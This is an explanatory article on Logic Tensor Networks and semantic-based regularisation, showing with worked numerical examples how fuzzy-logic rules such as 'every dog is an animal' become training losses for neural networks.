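# Logic Tensor Networks and semantic-based regularisation: imposing logical rules through a neural network's weights

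## What does it mean to impose logical knowledge on a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into numbers, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. Engineers adjust it on examples until its outputs are right, rather than writing out its behaviour step by step. Logical knowledge is a statement that people already hold to be true, such as "every dog is an animal", written precisely enough for a machine to check. Imposing that knowledge on a network means making its outputs agree with the statement, including on photographs that nobody has labelled. The field that studies combinations of neural networks and logic is called neurosymbolic AI.

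Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) and semantic-based regularisation (SBR) both convert a logical rule into a quantity that ordinary training can reduce. They change the network's weights but not its architecture.

### A function with adjustable weights

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), who built a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, describe a neural network as a very flexible function with many parameters. These parameters are the network's weights, and their values determine which function the network computes.

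Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. For each network weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved slightly. All these slopes together form the gradient, and training repeats one move many times:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The smallest possible network has one weight w and output w·x. With w = 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3, the output is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is −8, so a step with η = 0.05 moves w to 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. A real network has many weights arranged in layers, and the backpropagation algorithm computes their slopes from the output back to the first layer. It can do so only if every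 operation between the weights and the loss has a derivative, which is a problem for logic, as discussed later.

More training steps cannot always remove the error. Suppose the data pair the input 1 with the answer 1, and the input 2 with the answer 4. For any w, the toy network computes a straight line through the origin, and no such line passes through both points. Gradient descent settles at w = 1.8, which gives 1.8 and 3.6. With a second weight b, so that the output is w·x + b, the network can fit both points exactly (w = 3, b = −2).

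A network's hypothesis space is the set of functions it can compute as its weights vary. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (Daniele and Serafini, 2020) uses the term this way. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the permitted values of the weights instead, which is nearly equivalent for a fixed network because each setting of the weights determines one function. Capacity is the richness of this space. For logical rules, the most important question about capacity is whether the space contains a function that fits both the rules and the data. Fitting the rules alone is not enough, since a network that scores every photograph 0 for "dog" never breaks the rule that dogs are animals but can't identify any dogs.

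The loss ranks the functions in the hypothesis space but does not change which functions the space contains. Gradient descent moves among these functions and does not always reach the one with the lowest loss.

### A rule about two outputs

First-order logic is the standard formal language for general statements about objects. In it the running example reads

∀x Dog(x) → Animal(x)

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and here x ranges over photographs. Dog and Animal are predicates, properties that are true or false of each x. The arrow means "if … then", and it fails only when x is a dog and not an animal. A photograph of a cat or a teapot therefore satisfies the rule. Logicians treat the arrow as shorthand for "x is not a dog, or x is an animal", and Daniele and Serafini use the dog rule in that form as their first example.

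Two outputs of the network estimate the two predicates. Badreddine and colleagues give the example of a single image classifier with one output for each class, such as cat, dog or horse. The truth value of "x is a dog" is the number at the dog output.

Many classifiers assign each picture to only one class, so they end in a softmax, which forces the outputs to sum to 1. If Dog and Animal share a softmax, a picture that scores 0.9 for Dog can score at most 0.1 for Animal, so the network cannot recognise a dog without breaking the rule that every dog is an animal. Each output therefore needs its own function, usually a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1 independently of the other outputs.

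The rule adds to labelled examples mainly by covering more photographs. Each label concerns only one, whereas the rule also holds for unlabelled photographs, which are easy to collect.

### Why true and false give no gradient

Suppose a network scores a photograph of a terrier 0.8 for Dog and 0.3 for Animal. If we round these scores to true and false, the photograph counts as a dog but not an animal, which violates the rule that every dog is an animal. A loss based on the rounded values might equal 1 when the rule is violated and 0 otherwise.

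If a small change to one network weight raises Animal from 0.30 to 0.31, the output has improved, but its rounded value is still "false" and the loss is still 1. The slope of the loss is zero here, as it is for nearly every weight at nearly every setting, so the gradient step changes nothing. The loss changes only when Animal crosses 0.5, where it jumps and therefore has no slope.

Fuzzy logic addresses this problem by replacing true and false with truth degrees, numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and replacing "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" with arithmetic on those numbers. Because the arithmetic is smooth, at least in most places, a small improvement in a score produces a small improvement in the rule's truth degree. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) study what happens when such formulas are used as losses, and they place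 the logics underlying LTN and SBR in one family.

### The arithmetic of truth degrees

If a and b are the truth degrees of A and B, then "not A" has degree 1 − a. For example, if Dog has degree 0.8, "not a dog" has degree 0.2.

For "and", fuzzy logic uses a t-norm, a function T that takes two truth degrees and returns one. It must meet four conditions: the order of the inputs does not matter, the grouping of three or more does not matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and T(a, 1) = a. Many functions meet these conditions. The three standard ones are the product, the Łukasiewicz t-norm and the Gödel t-norm, which takes the smaller of the two values. Each t-norm has a matching "or", given by 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), because "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)".

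Implication is less settled, and there are two usual ways to build it.

The rule "if A then B" can be read as "not A or B". With the product t-norm, its truth value is 1 − a(1 − b) = 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. For the terrier, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, which gives 1 − 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.44.

The other way produces a residuum, the largest degree z for which T(a, z) does not exceed b. Loosely, this is how true a second statement can be before "A and that statement" becomes truer than B. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm the condition is a + z − 1 ≤ b, so the residuum is min(1, 1 − a + b), and the terrier gets 0.5. Both ways give this formula for the Łukasiewicz t-norm, but they give different formulas for the product t-norm, whose residuum is b/a, capped at 1.

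The table shows the value of each operation for the terrier, with a = 0.8 for Dog and b = 0.3 for Animal. The residuum column applies when a is greater than b; otherwise the residuum is 1.

| t-norm | A and B | A or B | A → B, from "not A or B" | A → B, as a residuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab = 0.24 | a + b − ab = 0.86 | 1 − a + ab = 0.44 | b/a = 0.375 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) = 0.1 | min(1, a + b) = 1 | min(1, 1 − a + b) = 0.5 | min(1, 1 − a + b) = 0.5 |
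| Gödel | min(a, b) = 0.3 | max(a, b) = 0.8 | max(1 − a, b) = 0.3 | b = 0.3 |

Raising the truth value of Animal from 0.30 to 0.31 increases the product form of the rule from 0.44 to 0.448, so training now has a slope to follow.

Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024) point out in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* that all these versions agree with ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1. For values in between, the versions differ from ordinary logic and from each other. For example, if a network gives Dog a truth degree of 0.5 for a photograph, the product form, 1 − a + ab, gives "every dog is a dog" a truth degree of only 0.75, while the Łukasiewicz form gives it 1. The product form therefore penalises the network for being unsure, even though the statement cannot be false. However, following logic more closely does not necessarily make training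 more effective. Van Krieken and colleagues found that the largest gains over a purely supervised network came from non-standard combinations of operators that break the usual logical laws.

Badreddine and colleagues interpret truth degrees as the system's confidence in a formula. Truth degrees lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, but they are not probabilities. If "x is a dog" has degree 0.8, the product t-norm gives "x is a dog and x is a dog" a degree of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, whereas a probability of 0.8 would stay the same.

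No one can check "for every x" on every possible photograph, so both methods evaluate the rule on the available data and combine the results, most simply by averaging. Take the terrier, a cat (Dog 0.1, Animal 0.9) and a well-classified spaniel (Dog 0.9, Animal 0.9). The product form gives truth degrees of 0.44, 0.99 and 0.91. Their average, 0.78, is the rule's satisfaction on those three photographs. A rule loss is any training penalty that grows as satisfaction falls; here it could be 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. Neither the satisfaction nor the loss shows whether the rule holds for a fourth photograph.

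### Where a rule can act

A truth degree is only a measurement. There are three places to put it to use.

LTN and SBR impose rules through the training loss. They add a rule loss to the usual loss on labelled examples, and gradient descent reduces both together. When the network's outputs for the terrier photograph break the rule, the update changes weights that the network also uses for every other photograph, so the correction can improve or worsen its other predictions. After training, the network processes new photographs without the rule, so whether its outputs satisfy the rule depends on the trained weights.

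Another option is to build the rule into the architecture. Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, a method from the 1990s, turns a set of if-then rules into the layers and connections of a network and then trains that network. Daniele and Serafini's method, Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN), adds a final layer that adjusts the predictions towards the rules. In both cases the rule is part of the function the network computes, during training and afterwards.

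The last place to impose rules is a correction step at prediction time, when a separate procedure shifts a trained network's scores for new inputs to satisfy the rules better. Sacca’, Diligenti and Gori (2013), in *Collective Classification using Semantic Based Regularization*, extended SBR in this way for text categorisation. Collective classification means labelling linked objects together, so that each label can depend on the others. The correction step matters when the network has no access to the links. If it classifies a scientific paper from its words alone, it cannot apply a rule such as "papers share a topic with the papers they cite" at prediction time, so something outside the network must do so. This requires solving an optimisation problem for every batch of predictions.

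These categories overlap somewhat. Daniele and Serafini group Relational Neural Machines with their own method because the rules are part of the model in both, but Relational Neural Machines also solve an optimisation problem each time they predict.

Marra and colleagues compare putting rules in the loss with putting them in the architecture by how much control each gives the designer. A designer who builds rules into the architecture knows where each one acts and can edit it after training without starting again. If the rules are only in the loss, the knowledge is "only latently encoded in the weights", where nobody can locate or edit it. However, prediction then takes no more computation than it would without the rules, and the approach often scales much better.

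### Where the two methods came from

SBR is the older of the two methods and grew out of work at the University of Siena by a group around Marco Gori and Michelangelo Diligenti. *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints* (Diligenti, Gori and colleagues, 2010) used kernel machines instead of neural networks. A kernel machine scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to stored examples. The paper used the product t-norm to turn logical clauses into penalties, which it applied to both labelled and unlabelled points. One of its test problems uses a rule of the same form as the dog rule. The classes contain points drawn from increasingly large squares around a common centre, and anything in one class is known to be in the next.

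A companion paper, *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with First-Order Logic Constraints* (Diligenti, Gori and colleagues, 2023), which belongs to the same early work despite its later date, extended the method to statements with "for every" and "there exists". In one experiment, the learner had to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, using the rule that nearby points should receive the same label. With 8 labelled points, accuracy was 68.5 per cent with the rule and 53.5 per cent without it. With 12, it was 72.3 per cent with the rule and 71.2 per cent without it. The learner with the rule also had 100 unlabelled points to apply it to, so the gain comes from the rule and the extra data together.

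Luciano Serafini, of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, and Artur d'Avila Garcez, of City University London, introduced LTN in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016). They first defined a logical language, Real Logic, in which objects are lists of numbers and every formula has a truth degree. They then treated learning as a search for the interpretation of the symbols that best satisfies a set of formulas. Searching all possible interpretations is unfeasible, so they limited the search to a family of functions taken from a type of neural network. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies LTN to records of business processes such as loan applications, with a neural network supplying the truth degree of "approved".

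Although the two methods have different starting points, both aim to have the trained weights encode the rule. Sacca’ and colleagues acknowledged that standard SBR does not guarantee this, since the rules act "only at training time". In 2020, Daniele and Serafini argued that methods of this kind can impose a rule only if the network's hypothesis space already includes functions that satisfy it.

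## How does semantic-based regularisation turn a rule into a penalty?

SBR starts from a list of predicates and a list of rules about them. A program can look up some predicates, such as whether one scientific paper cites another. SBR learns a function for each of the others. In the running example, Dog and Animal become functions that take a photograph and return a truth degree, and the rule ∀x Dog(x) → Animal(x) becomes a condition on both functions.

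### The cost function

To translate a rule, SBR replaces the predicates with the functions and applies a t-norm and its implication. It then replaces "for all" with the average truth degree over the available data, and "there exists" with the maximum. The result, Φ, is the degree to which the whole rule is satisfied.

With the Łukasiewicz implication, min(1, 1 − a + b), the terrier from the earlier example (Dog 0.8, Animal 0.3) gets 0.5. The cat and the spaniel each get 1 because neither scores higher for Dog than for Animal, so the average is Φ = 0.83. The statement "there exists a dog" would get 0.9, the highest Dog score of the three.

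A rule that holds on all the data has Φ = 1, so SBR states each rule as the constraint 1 − Φ = 0 and penalises any shortfall. The cost that training minimises is

C = Σₖ ‖fₖ‖² + Σₕ λₕ (1 − Φₕ)

where k runs over the functions and h over the rules. The first term rewards smoothness, since ‖fₖ‖² is larger for a function that changes sharply between similar inputs. For neural networks, SBR usually penalises the sum of the squared network weights instead. In the second term, λₕ is the rule strength. With a strength of 1 the dog rule adds 0.17 to the cost, and with a strength of 10 it adds 1.7.

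Roychowdhury, Diligenti and Gori (2021), in *Regularizing deep networks with prior knowledge*, derive a loss of this kind from a stricter problem in which every rule must hold exactly. They relax it because a learning machine has limited computational power and because exact rules would conflict with the smoothness term. The relaxed problem always allows a compromise, so training can settle on weights with 1 − Φ above zero even if no weights satisfy the rule. When this happens, the loss does not show whether the rule was impossible to satisfy or training stopped too early.

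Averaging can hide a violated case among many satisfied ones. If one photograph in a thousand breaks the rule completely, Φ is still 0.999. Diligenti, Gori and colleagues (2011), in *Bridging logic and kernel machines*, also considered using the worst violation, so that the terrier alone would set the penalty at 0.5. Unlike the average, this preserves the logical link between the quantifiers ("there exists" means "not for all not"), but they thought averaging preferable when the rule is a soft penalty. Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning*, object that an average has no direct justification in logic, because "for all" is one long "and". They let the choice of t-norm determine the quantifier as well.

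Rules with several variables take a lot of computation. In a collection of 10,000 papers, a rule about pairs of papers has 100 million cases. If the rule begins "if x cites y", only pairs where x cites y can violate it, so SBR can skip the rest.

### Labelled examples as rules

The cost above has no separate term for labelled data because SBR can write labels as rules too. Let LabelledDog(x) be true for the photographs that people have labelled as dogs. The labels then amount to

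∀x LabelledDog(x) → Dog(x)

For a labelled photograph the left side is 1. If the function gives it a score of f, the Łukasiewicz implication gives min(1, 1 − 1 + f) = min(1, f), and the penalty is

1 − min(1, f) = max(0, 1 − f)

This is the hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines, a type of kernel machine. It is zero once the score reaches 1 and rises in a straight line as the score falls below 1. Unlabelled photographs satisfy the rule automatically, so SBR averages over only the labelled ones. If the function ends in a sigmoid, its score never exceeds 1 and the penalty is 1 − f.

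In *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms*, Giannini, Marra and colleagues (2019) build each t-norm from a one-variable function, its generator, which they also use to turn truth degrees into penalties. The Łukasiewicz generator gives 1 − f again, while the product generator gives −log f, the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. For a labelled dog with a score of 0.1, the Łukasiewicz penalty is 0.9 and the product penalty is 2.3. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network learned faster with cross-entropy than with 1 − f, and faster still with some less common t-norms.

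Labels and general rules therefore enter the cost function in the same way. A label is a rule about one photograph, and a general rule with a high enough strength can outweigh it.

### Kernel machines and the representer theorem

The first versions of SBR used kernel machines, which often measure similarity with the Gaussian kernel K(x′, x). Its value is close to 1 when x′ and x are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. The functions available with this kernel form a space with infinitely many dimensions, so a computer cannot search it directly.

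The representer theorem, which Diligenti and colleagues extended to logical rules in their 2010 paper, makes the search finite. It shows that the best function for each predicate has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

where i runs over all the examples, labelled and unlabelled. Training only has to find one coefficient wᵢ per example for each predicate.

The proof splits any candidate function into g + v, where g is a weighted sum of the kernel functions centred on the examples and v is orthogonal to all of them. In these function spaces, the value of a function at an example equals its inner product with the kernel function centred there, so v is zero at every example. The penalties for labels and rules depend only on the function's values at the examples, so v does not affect them. But v adds ‖v‖² to the smoothness term, so the best function has v = 0.

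The theorem also gives a Gaussian kernel machine one coefficient for every example, so it can produce any set of values on distinct examples. It can therefore satisfy any rules and labels that are consistent with each other on the training data, although the smoothness term may prevent it from doing so. A neural network of fixed size is not guaranteed to have this capacity.

The early experiments suggest that rules help most when labels are scarce. In a 2011 paper, Diligenti and colleagues tested an artificial task with points in 100 dimensions. With 100 labelled points and no unlabelled ones, accuracy was 59.8 per cent. Adding 50 unlabelled points on which to apply the rules raised accuracy to 80.6 per cent. With 1,000 labelled points, the same addition lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 91.6 per cent.

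They also assigned tags to bibliography entries, using 115 rules such as "anything tagged chemistry is also science". The F1 score combines the share of assigned tags that are correct with the share of correct tags that the system finds. With the 100 most popular tags, F1 over all tagging decisions together rose from 0.140 to 0.155, and the average F1 of the individual tags rose from 0.042 to 0.055. The tags assigned to new entries broke the rules much less often, but most tags were still wrong or missing.

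### Why some rules are hard to train

With labels alone, the training objective of a kernel machine is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor one. Adding rules generally makes the objective non-convex. In the early papers, training therefore used only the labels until convergence and then added the rules, so that the second stage began near a good solution.

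Diligenti, Gori and Scoca (2016), in *Learning Efficiently in Semantic Based Regularization*, used neural networks in SBR for the first time and studied which rules cause the trouble. Their analysis begins by listing every combination of truth values that satisfies a rule. The dog rule has three: dog and animal, not dog but animal, and neither. Writing the rule as "one of these three holds" and applying the product t-norm gives the following penalty, where d and a are the scores for Dog and Animal:

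(1 − da) · (1 − (1 − d)a) · (1 − (1 − d)(1 − a))

The penalty is zero only at the three combinations that satisfy the rule, where one of the three brackets is zero. Each is a separate local minimum. If the network is certain that a photograph of a cat does not show a dog, then d = 0 and the penalty becomes a(1 − a), which is 0 at either end and 0.25 in the middle. Gradient descent then pushes an Animal score of 0.4 down to 0 and a score of 0.6 up to 1. The logical rule allows either answer for this photograph, but the penalty pushes the network towards whichever is nearer.

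In general, the penalty for a rule written this way has as many local minima as there are combinations of truth values that satisfy the rule. "Exactly one of seven classes" has seven minima for each photograph, and the numbers multiply across photographs. Logical inference is hard because it may have to search through these combinations. With the penalty, the difficulty becomes choosing among the minima.

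The set of scores with zero penalty depends on how one writes the rule. The shorter product form "not dog or animal" gives the penalty d(1 − a), which is zero whenever d = 0 or a = 1. These scores form one connected region instead of three separate points. The penalty is still not convex, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give zero penalty but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.25.

### Rules that give a convex penalty

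The Łukasiewicz implication removes that bump. Its penalty for the dog rule is max(0, d − a), which is zero whenever Animal scores at least as high as Dog.

The 2016 paper by Diligenti and colleagues proves that the same holds for all universally quantified definite clauses. A definite clause has one or more conditions joined by "and" on the left and a single conclusion on the right, such as "if x has stripes and hooves, then x is a zebra". With n conditions, the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives the left side the value

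max(0, f₁ + … + fₙ − n + 1)

The left side is the larger of two linear functions, so it is convex. It stays convex when we subtract the score of the conclusion, which is linear, and replace negative results with 0. The average over all photographs is therefore also convex. If stripes score 0.9, hooves 0.8 and zebra 0.4, the left side is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.3.

Giannini, Diligenti and colleagues (2018), in *On a Convex Logic Fragment for Learning and Reasoning*, identified all the Łukasiewicz formulas with convex penalties. This larger set includes "every animal is a bird, a frog or a mammal" if "or" adds the truth degrees and caps the sum at 1. This "or" makes the rule looser, because a photograph that scores 1 for Animal and one third for each of the three groups satisfies it perfectly, even though the scores don't favour any group.

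All these results concern the outputs. The penalty is convex in the scores d and a, but training changes the weights that produce them. Giannini and colleagues show that the penalty is also convex in the weights when the outputs are linear in them, as in a kernel machine. Even there, a sigmoid on the output breaks convexity in general, so they drop the sigmoid and add constraints that keep the outputs between 0 and 1.

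A deep network is not linear in its weights, so a penalty that is convex in the outputs may not be convex in the weights. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight in each, so that Animal = w₁w₂ for a photograph with input 1, and Dog is fixed at 1. The penalty is then max(0, 1 − w₁w₂). It is 0 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and at w₁ = w₂ = −1, but 1 at the halfway point, w₁ = w₂ = 0, so it is not convex in the weights. Both slopes are also zero at the halfway point, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. For a deep network, a convex rule therefore adds no separate minima at the level of the outputs, but the minima that come from the network itself remain.

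### Convex rules first

The 2016 paper bases a training plan on these results. Training first uses only the convex rules, including the labels, until the gradient is almost zero, and then adds the other rules. It can also add the harder rules gradually, starting with those that have the fewest satisfying combinations.

To test the method, Diligenti and colleagues adapted a logic puzzle in which a program identifies an animal from clues about its features. They replaced the clues with photographs of seven animals: albatross, cheetah, giraffe, ostrich, penguin, tiger and zebra. Training used 3,505 images and 33 predicates, each computed by its own network with one hidden layer. Seven of the predicates were final answers, and the rest were intermediate clues. The test images were available during training without their labels, so the rules applied to them too.

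The definite clauses alone raised the F1 score by 2 points over networks without rules. Adding every rule from the start gave only a small further gain, but adding the non-convex rules after convergence gave a larger one. The order of training therefore mattered even though the networks were not convex in their weights. The experiment covers one small dataset, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

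### Correcting the outputs at test time

SBR's collective classification step searches for new truth degrees, f̄, that stay close to the trained network's outputs and satisfy the rules better. It minimises

½ Σₖ |f̄ₖ − fₖ|² + Σₕ (1 − Φₕ(f̄))

over the test data. The network weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the truth degrees themselves.

For the terrier alone, with scores of 0.8 for Dog and 0.3 for Animal and the Łukasiewicz rule, both scores are 0.55 at the minimum. The rule now holds, but Dog has fallen by as much as Animal has risen, because the rule does not show which score was wrong. Roychowdhury and colleagues address this by penalising changes to a predicate's score more heavily if the predicate was more accurate on held-out data. If Dog had an accuracy of 0.9 and Animal 0.6, both scores would settle at 0.6 instead.

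The convexity results apply in full here because this step changes the outputs themselves. Giannini and colleagues show that, with rules from the convex set, the correction becomes a quadratic programming problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. The step can also handle a predicate with no trained function by starting all its values at 0.5 and adjusting them according to the rules. *Semantic-based regularization for learning and inference* (Diligenti, Gori and Saccà, 2017) extended the theory to objects that have no features and are known only by an identifier.

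Sacca’ and colleagues added this step because training alone does not guarantee that the weights encode the rules. In 2016, Diligenti and colleagues gave the more specific reason that the input features might not be powerful enough for the networks to obey the rules on the test images. Training had already applied the rules to those images, so any remaining violations had to come from incomplete optimisation, a compromise with the other terms in the cost, or a network that could not do better with its inputs, rather than from a failure to generalise to new photographs. In their experiment, the correction improved the results significantly, and the staged plan helped again.

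Roychowdhury and colleagues tested training and correction separately on larger image collections, again starting with convex rules. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The rules mostly described which classes belong to which groups. ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 are image networks with 32 and 50 layers. The table shows the percentage of test images each version misclassified.

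| Test | No rules | Rules in the correction only | Rules in training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 7.51 | 7.09 | 6.85 | 6.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, 10% of the training data | 26.62 | 25.51 | 25.04 | 24.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 25.8 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 24.70 | 24.10 | not tested | not tested |

Using the rules in training helped more than the correction alone, and combining the two helped most. However, training again applied the rules to the test images, without their labels, so some of the gain may not carry over to new photographs. Roychowdhury and colleagues conclude that the gain is larger when training data is scarce. On CIFAR-10 this is true in percentage points (1.97 with scarce data against 0.91 with more), but the gain with scarce data is a smaller share of the errors (7 per cent against 12 per cent).

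On ImageNet, where retraining whole networks would have taken too much computation, the researchers retrained only the output layers and used the rules only in the correction. With half of the labels and the correction, one 200-layer network had an error of 20.7 per cent, close to the 20.1 per cent it reached with all the labels and no rules.

They say a trained network may still break the rules on test data because it generalises poorly or because its architecture lacks the predictive power to follow them. The correction can help in both cases because it does not need the network to represent the rule. They add that LTN translates rules in the same way as SBR but applies them only during training.

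## How does a Logic Tensor Network learn from a set of formulas?

LTN begins with a logical language, whereas SBR begins with a learning machine and adds penalties to its cost function. In LTN, a designer writes down formulas and attaches numbers and neural networks to the symbols in them. Training then adjusts the network weights to make all the formulas as true as possible at once. The arithmetic of truth degrees is the same as in SBR, so most of what is new is the language and the way LTN combines many truth degrees into one.

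### Real Logic

LTN's language, Real Logic, has the symbols of first-order logic: constants (names for particular objects), variables, functions, predicates, connectives and quantifiers. It also includes a grounding, which gives every symbol a numerical interpretation. The grounding can connect the word "Dog" to photographs, a connection that formulas in ordinary logic do not contain.

| Symbol | What the grounding assigns to it | Example |
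|---|---|---|
| Constant | A vector of numbers, or a larger array | The pixels of one photograph |
| Variable | A finite sequence of such vectors | A batch of 64 photographs |
| Function | A function that returns numbers | A network that predicts the price of a house |
| Predicate | A function that returns a truth degree | A network with a sigmoid output for Dog |

Some groundings stay fixed, such as the pixels of a photograph, while others depend on numbers learned during training. The grounding of a constant can also be learned. If the data contain only a person's name, LTN can give that person a random vector and adjust it during training. The learned vector is called an embedding.

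In Real Logic, a variable x stands for a whole sequence of objects, rather than one object at a time as in ordinary logic, so with a batch of 64 photographs Dog(x) is a list of 64 truth degrees. With two variables the list becomes a grid. Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli (2024), in *LTNtorch*, trace the formula ∀x ∃y (P(x, y) ∧ Q(y)) for three values of x and two of y. The network for P fills a grid of six truth degrees, and LTN multiplies each one by the truth degree of Q for the same y. "There exists" reduces the two numbers for each x to one, and "for all" reduces the resulting three numbers to one. Every step has a derivative, so backpropagation can run from the final number through the formula into the networks for P and Q.

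Badreddine and colleagues add two forms of quantifier that matter in practice. A guarded quantifier covers only the examples that meet a condition. Suppose three examples have truth degrees of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the first fails the condition. The guarded average is 0.75. Writing the condition as "if … then" instead gives 0.83, because the first example then counts as fully true. A diagonal quantifier pairs two sequences in order, matching the first photograph with the first label and so on, instead of trying every combination.

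### The two aggregators

LTN reduces a list of truth degrees to one number with a generalised mean. For "there exists" it uses

(1/n · Σᵢ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

and for "for all" it applies the same mean to the errors, 1 − aᵢ, and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (1/n · Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p is at least 1. With p = 1, both formulas give the plain average. As p grows, the result of the first moves towards the largest truth degree and that of the second towards the smallest. In the first section, the terrier, the cat and the spaniel had truth degrees of 0.44, 0.99 and 0.91 for the dog rule, and Dog scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9.

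| Formula | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 6 | Limit for large p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dog is an animal | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| There exists a dog | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The exponent p therefore controls how much a single exception lowers the satisfaction. When one photograph in a thousand breaks a rule completely, the plain average barely changes, but the satisfaction falls to 0.97 with p = 2 and to 0.68 with p = 6. Badreddine and colleagues describe a low p as meaning roughly that the formula holds for some x, and a higher p as meaning that it holds for most.

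Training usually uses p = 2, because a higher value makes the optimiser concentrate on outliers, so it generalises poorly and tends to get stuck. Querying a formula uses p = 5, because exceptions matter more there.

### One satisfaction score

The designer collects the formulas in a knowledge base, K. Labels go into it as formulas. If x₊ ranges over the photographs that people have labelled as dogs, and x₋ over the rest, the labels become

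∀x₊ Dog(x₊) and ∀x₋ ¬Dog(x₋)

A formula can also state a vaguer label, such as "this image shows an eight or a nine".

LTN then combines the truth degrees of all the formulas into a single satisfaction score, SatAgg, usually with the "for all" aggregator again and p = 2. Training minimises

L = 1 − SatAgg

and can add a penalty on large network weights. Take two formulas, the dog rule and the label formula for the terrier and the spaniel. With p = 2 the label formula has a truth degree of 0.84 and the rule 0.67, so SatAgg is 0.74 and the loss is 0.26. The rule accounts for about four fifths of the squared error. If training raises the terrier's Animal score from 0.3 to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.12, and the labels account for most of what is left.

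Satisfaction differs from accuracy. If a classifier gives every dog 0.7 and counts anything above 0.5 as a dog, it classifies every dog correctly, but the label formula has a truth degree of only 0.7, so training continues.

Rules can also replace missing labels. Badreddine and colleagues classified 200 crabs by colour (blue or orange) and sex, using five body measurements. They supplied only positive labels, plus two rules that took the place of negative examples: no crab is both blue and orange, and no crab is both male and female. During training, they also queried formulas that were not in the knowledge base. "If a crab is blue, it is not orange" moved towards true, but this is weak evidence of reasoning, because the product arithmetic gives it the same value as the training rule, 1 − ab, where a and b are the truth values of "blue" and "orange". "Every blue crab is male" moved towards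 false, a result that neither rule implies.

### The hypothesis space in the definition

Badreddine and colleagues define an LTN theory as a triple, ⟨K, G(· | θ), Θ⟩. K is the set of formulas. G(· | θ) is the grounding, which depends on the adjustable numbers θ. Θ is the hypothesis space, the set of values that θ may take. Learning means finding

θ* = argmax SatAgg, over all θ in Θ

The best score is therefore the highest that this family of networks can reach, and the definition does not guarantee that it equals 1. Using a different network with the same formulas gives a different theory.

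A designer can also use Θ to impose a rule directly. In an example that sorts iris flowers into three species, the three outputs share a softmax, which makes the species mutually exclusive, so the knowledge base has no rule for this. One softmax over all four crab labels would not work, since a crab can be both blue and male. The crab exclusions are instead written as formulas, which training may satisfy to varying degrees.

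The definition of logical consequence also depends on Θ. A formula follows from a theory, to a chosen degree q, if every θ in Θ that satisfies the theory to at least q also satisfies the formula to at least q. If the network is too weak for any θ in Θ to satisfy the theory to that degree, every formula follows, because there can be no counterexample. Contradictory premises have the same effect in ordinary logic.

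Training alone is also a poor test of whether a formula follows from a theory. Suppose the theory contains only "A or B". A does not follow from it, because A can be false while B is true. But if a and b, the truth degrees of A and B, both start at 0, training makes A true anyway. The product "or" has a slope of 1 − b for a and 1 − a for b, so gradient descent raises both together until they equal 1, as happened in all ten runs by Badreddine and colleagues. They found the counterexample by searching for values that keep the theory's truth degree above 0.95 while making A as false as possible. With a large network, such a search can fail even when a counterexample exists.

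### What sets the emphasis

Both LTN and SBR can treat labels as formulas. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez said in 2016 that they shared this idea with *Bridging logic and kernel machines*, one of the early SBR papers. The methods differ in that an LTN knowledge base has no other place for labels, and no separate number that sets how much they count.

In SBR, the designer gives each rule a strength λ. LTN has no built-in rule strengths, so emphasis depends on three other choices. The exponent inside a formula sets how much its worst examples count, and the exponent in SatAgg sets how much the worst formulas count. The third choice is how to divide the knowledge into formulas, because each formula enters SatAgg once. For example, writing three label formulas, one per species, gives each species equal standing however many flowers it has.

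This saves the designer from choosing a λ for every rule, but it can also weight rules in ways nobody intended. *logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) examines a version of "for all" that adds up the logarithms of the truth degrees. With a batch of m examples, the total gradient from such a formula is m times as large as that from a "there exists" formula, so increasing the batch size gives "for all" rules more weight relative to "there exists" rules. The paper replaces the sum with an average. The generalised mean avoids the problem because it already divides by n.

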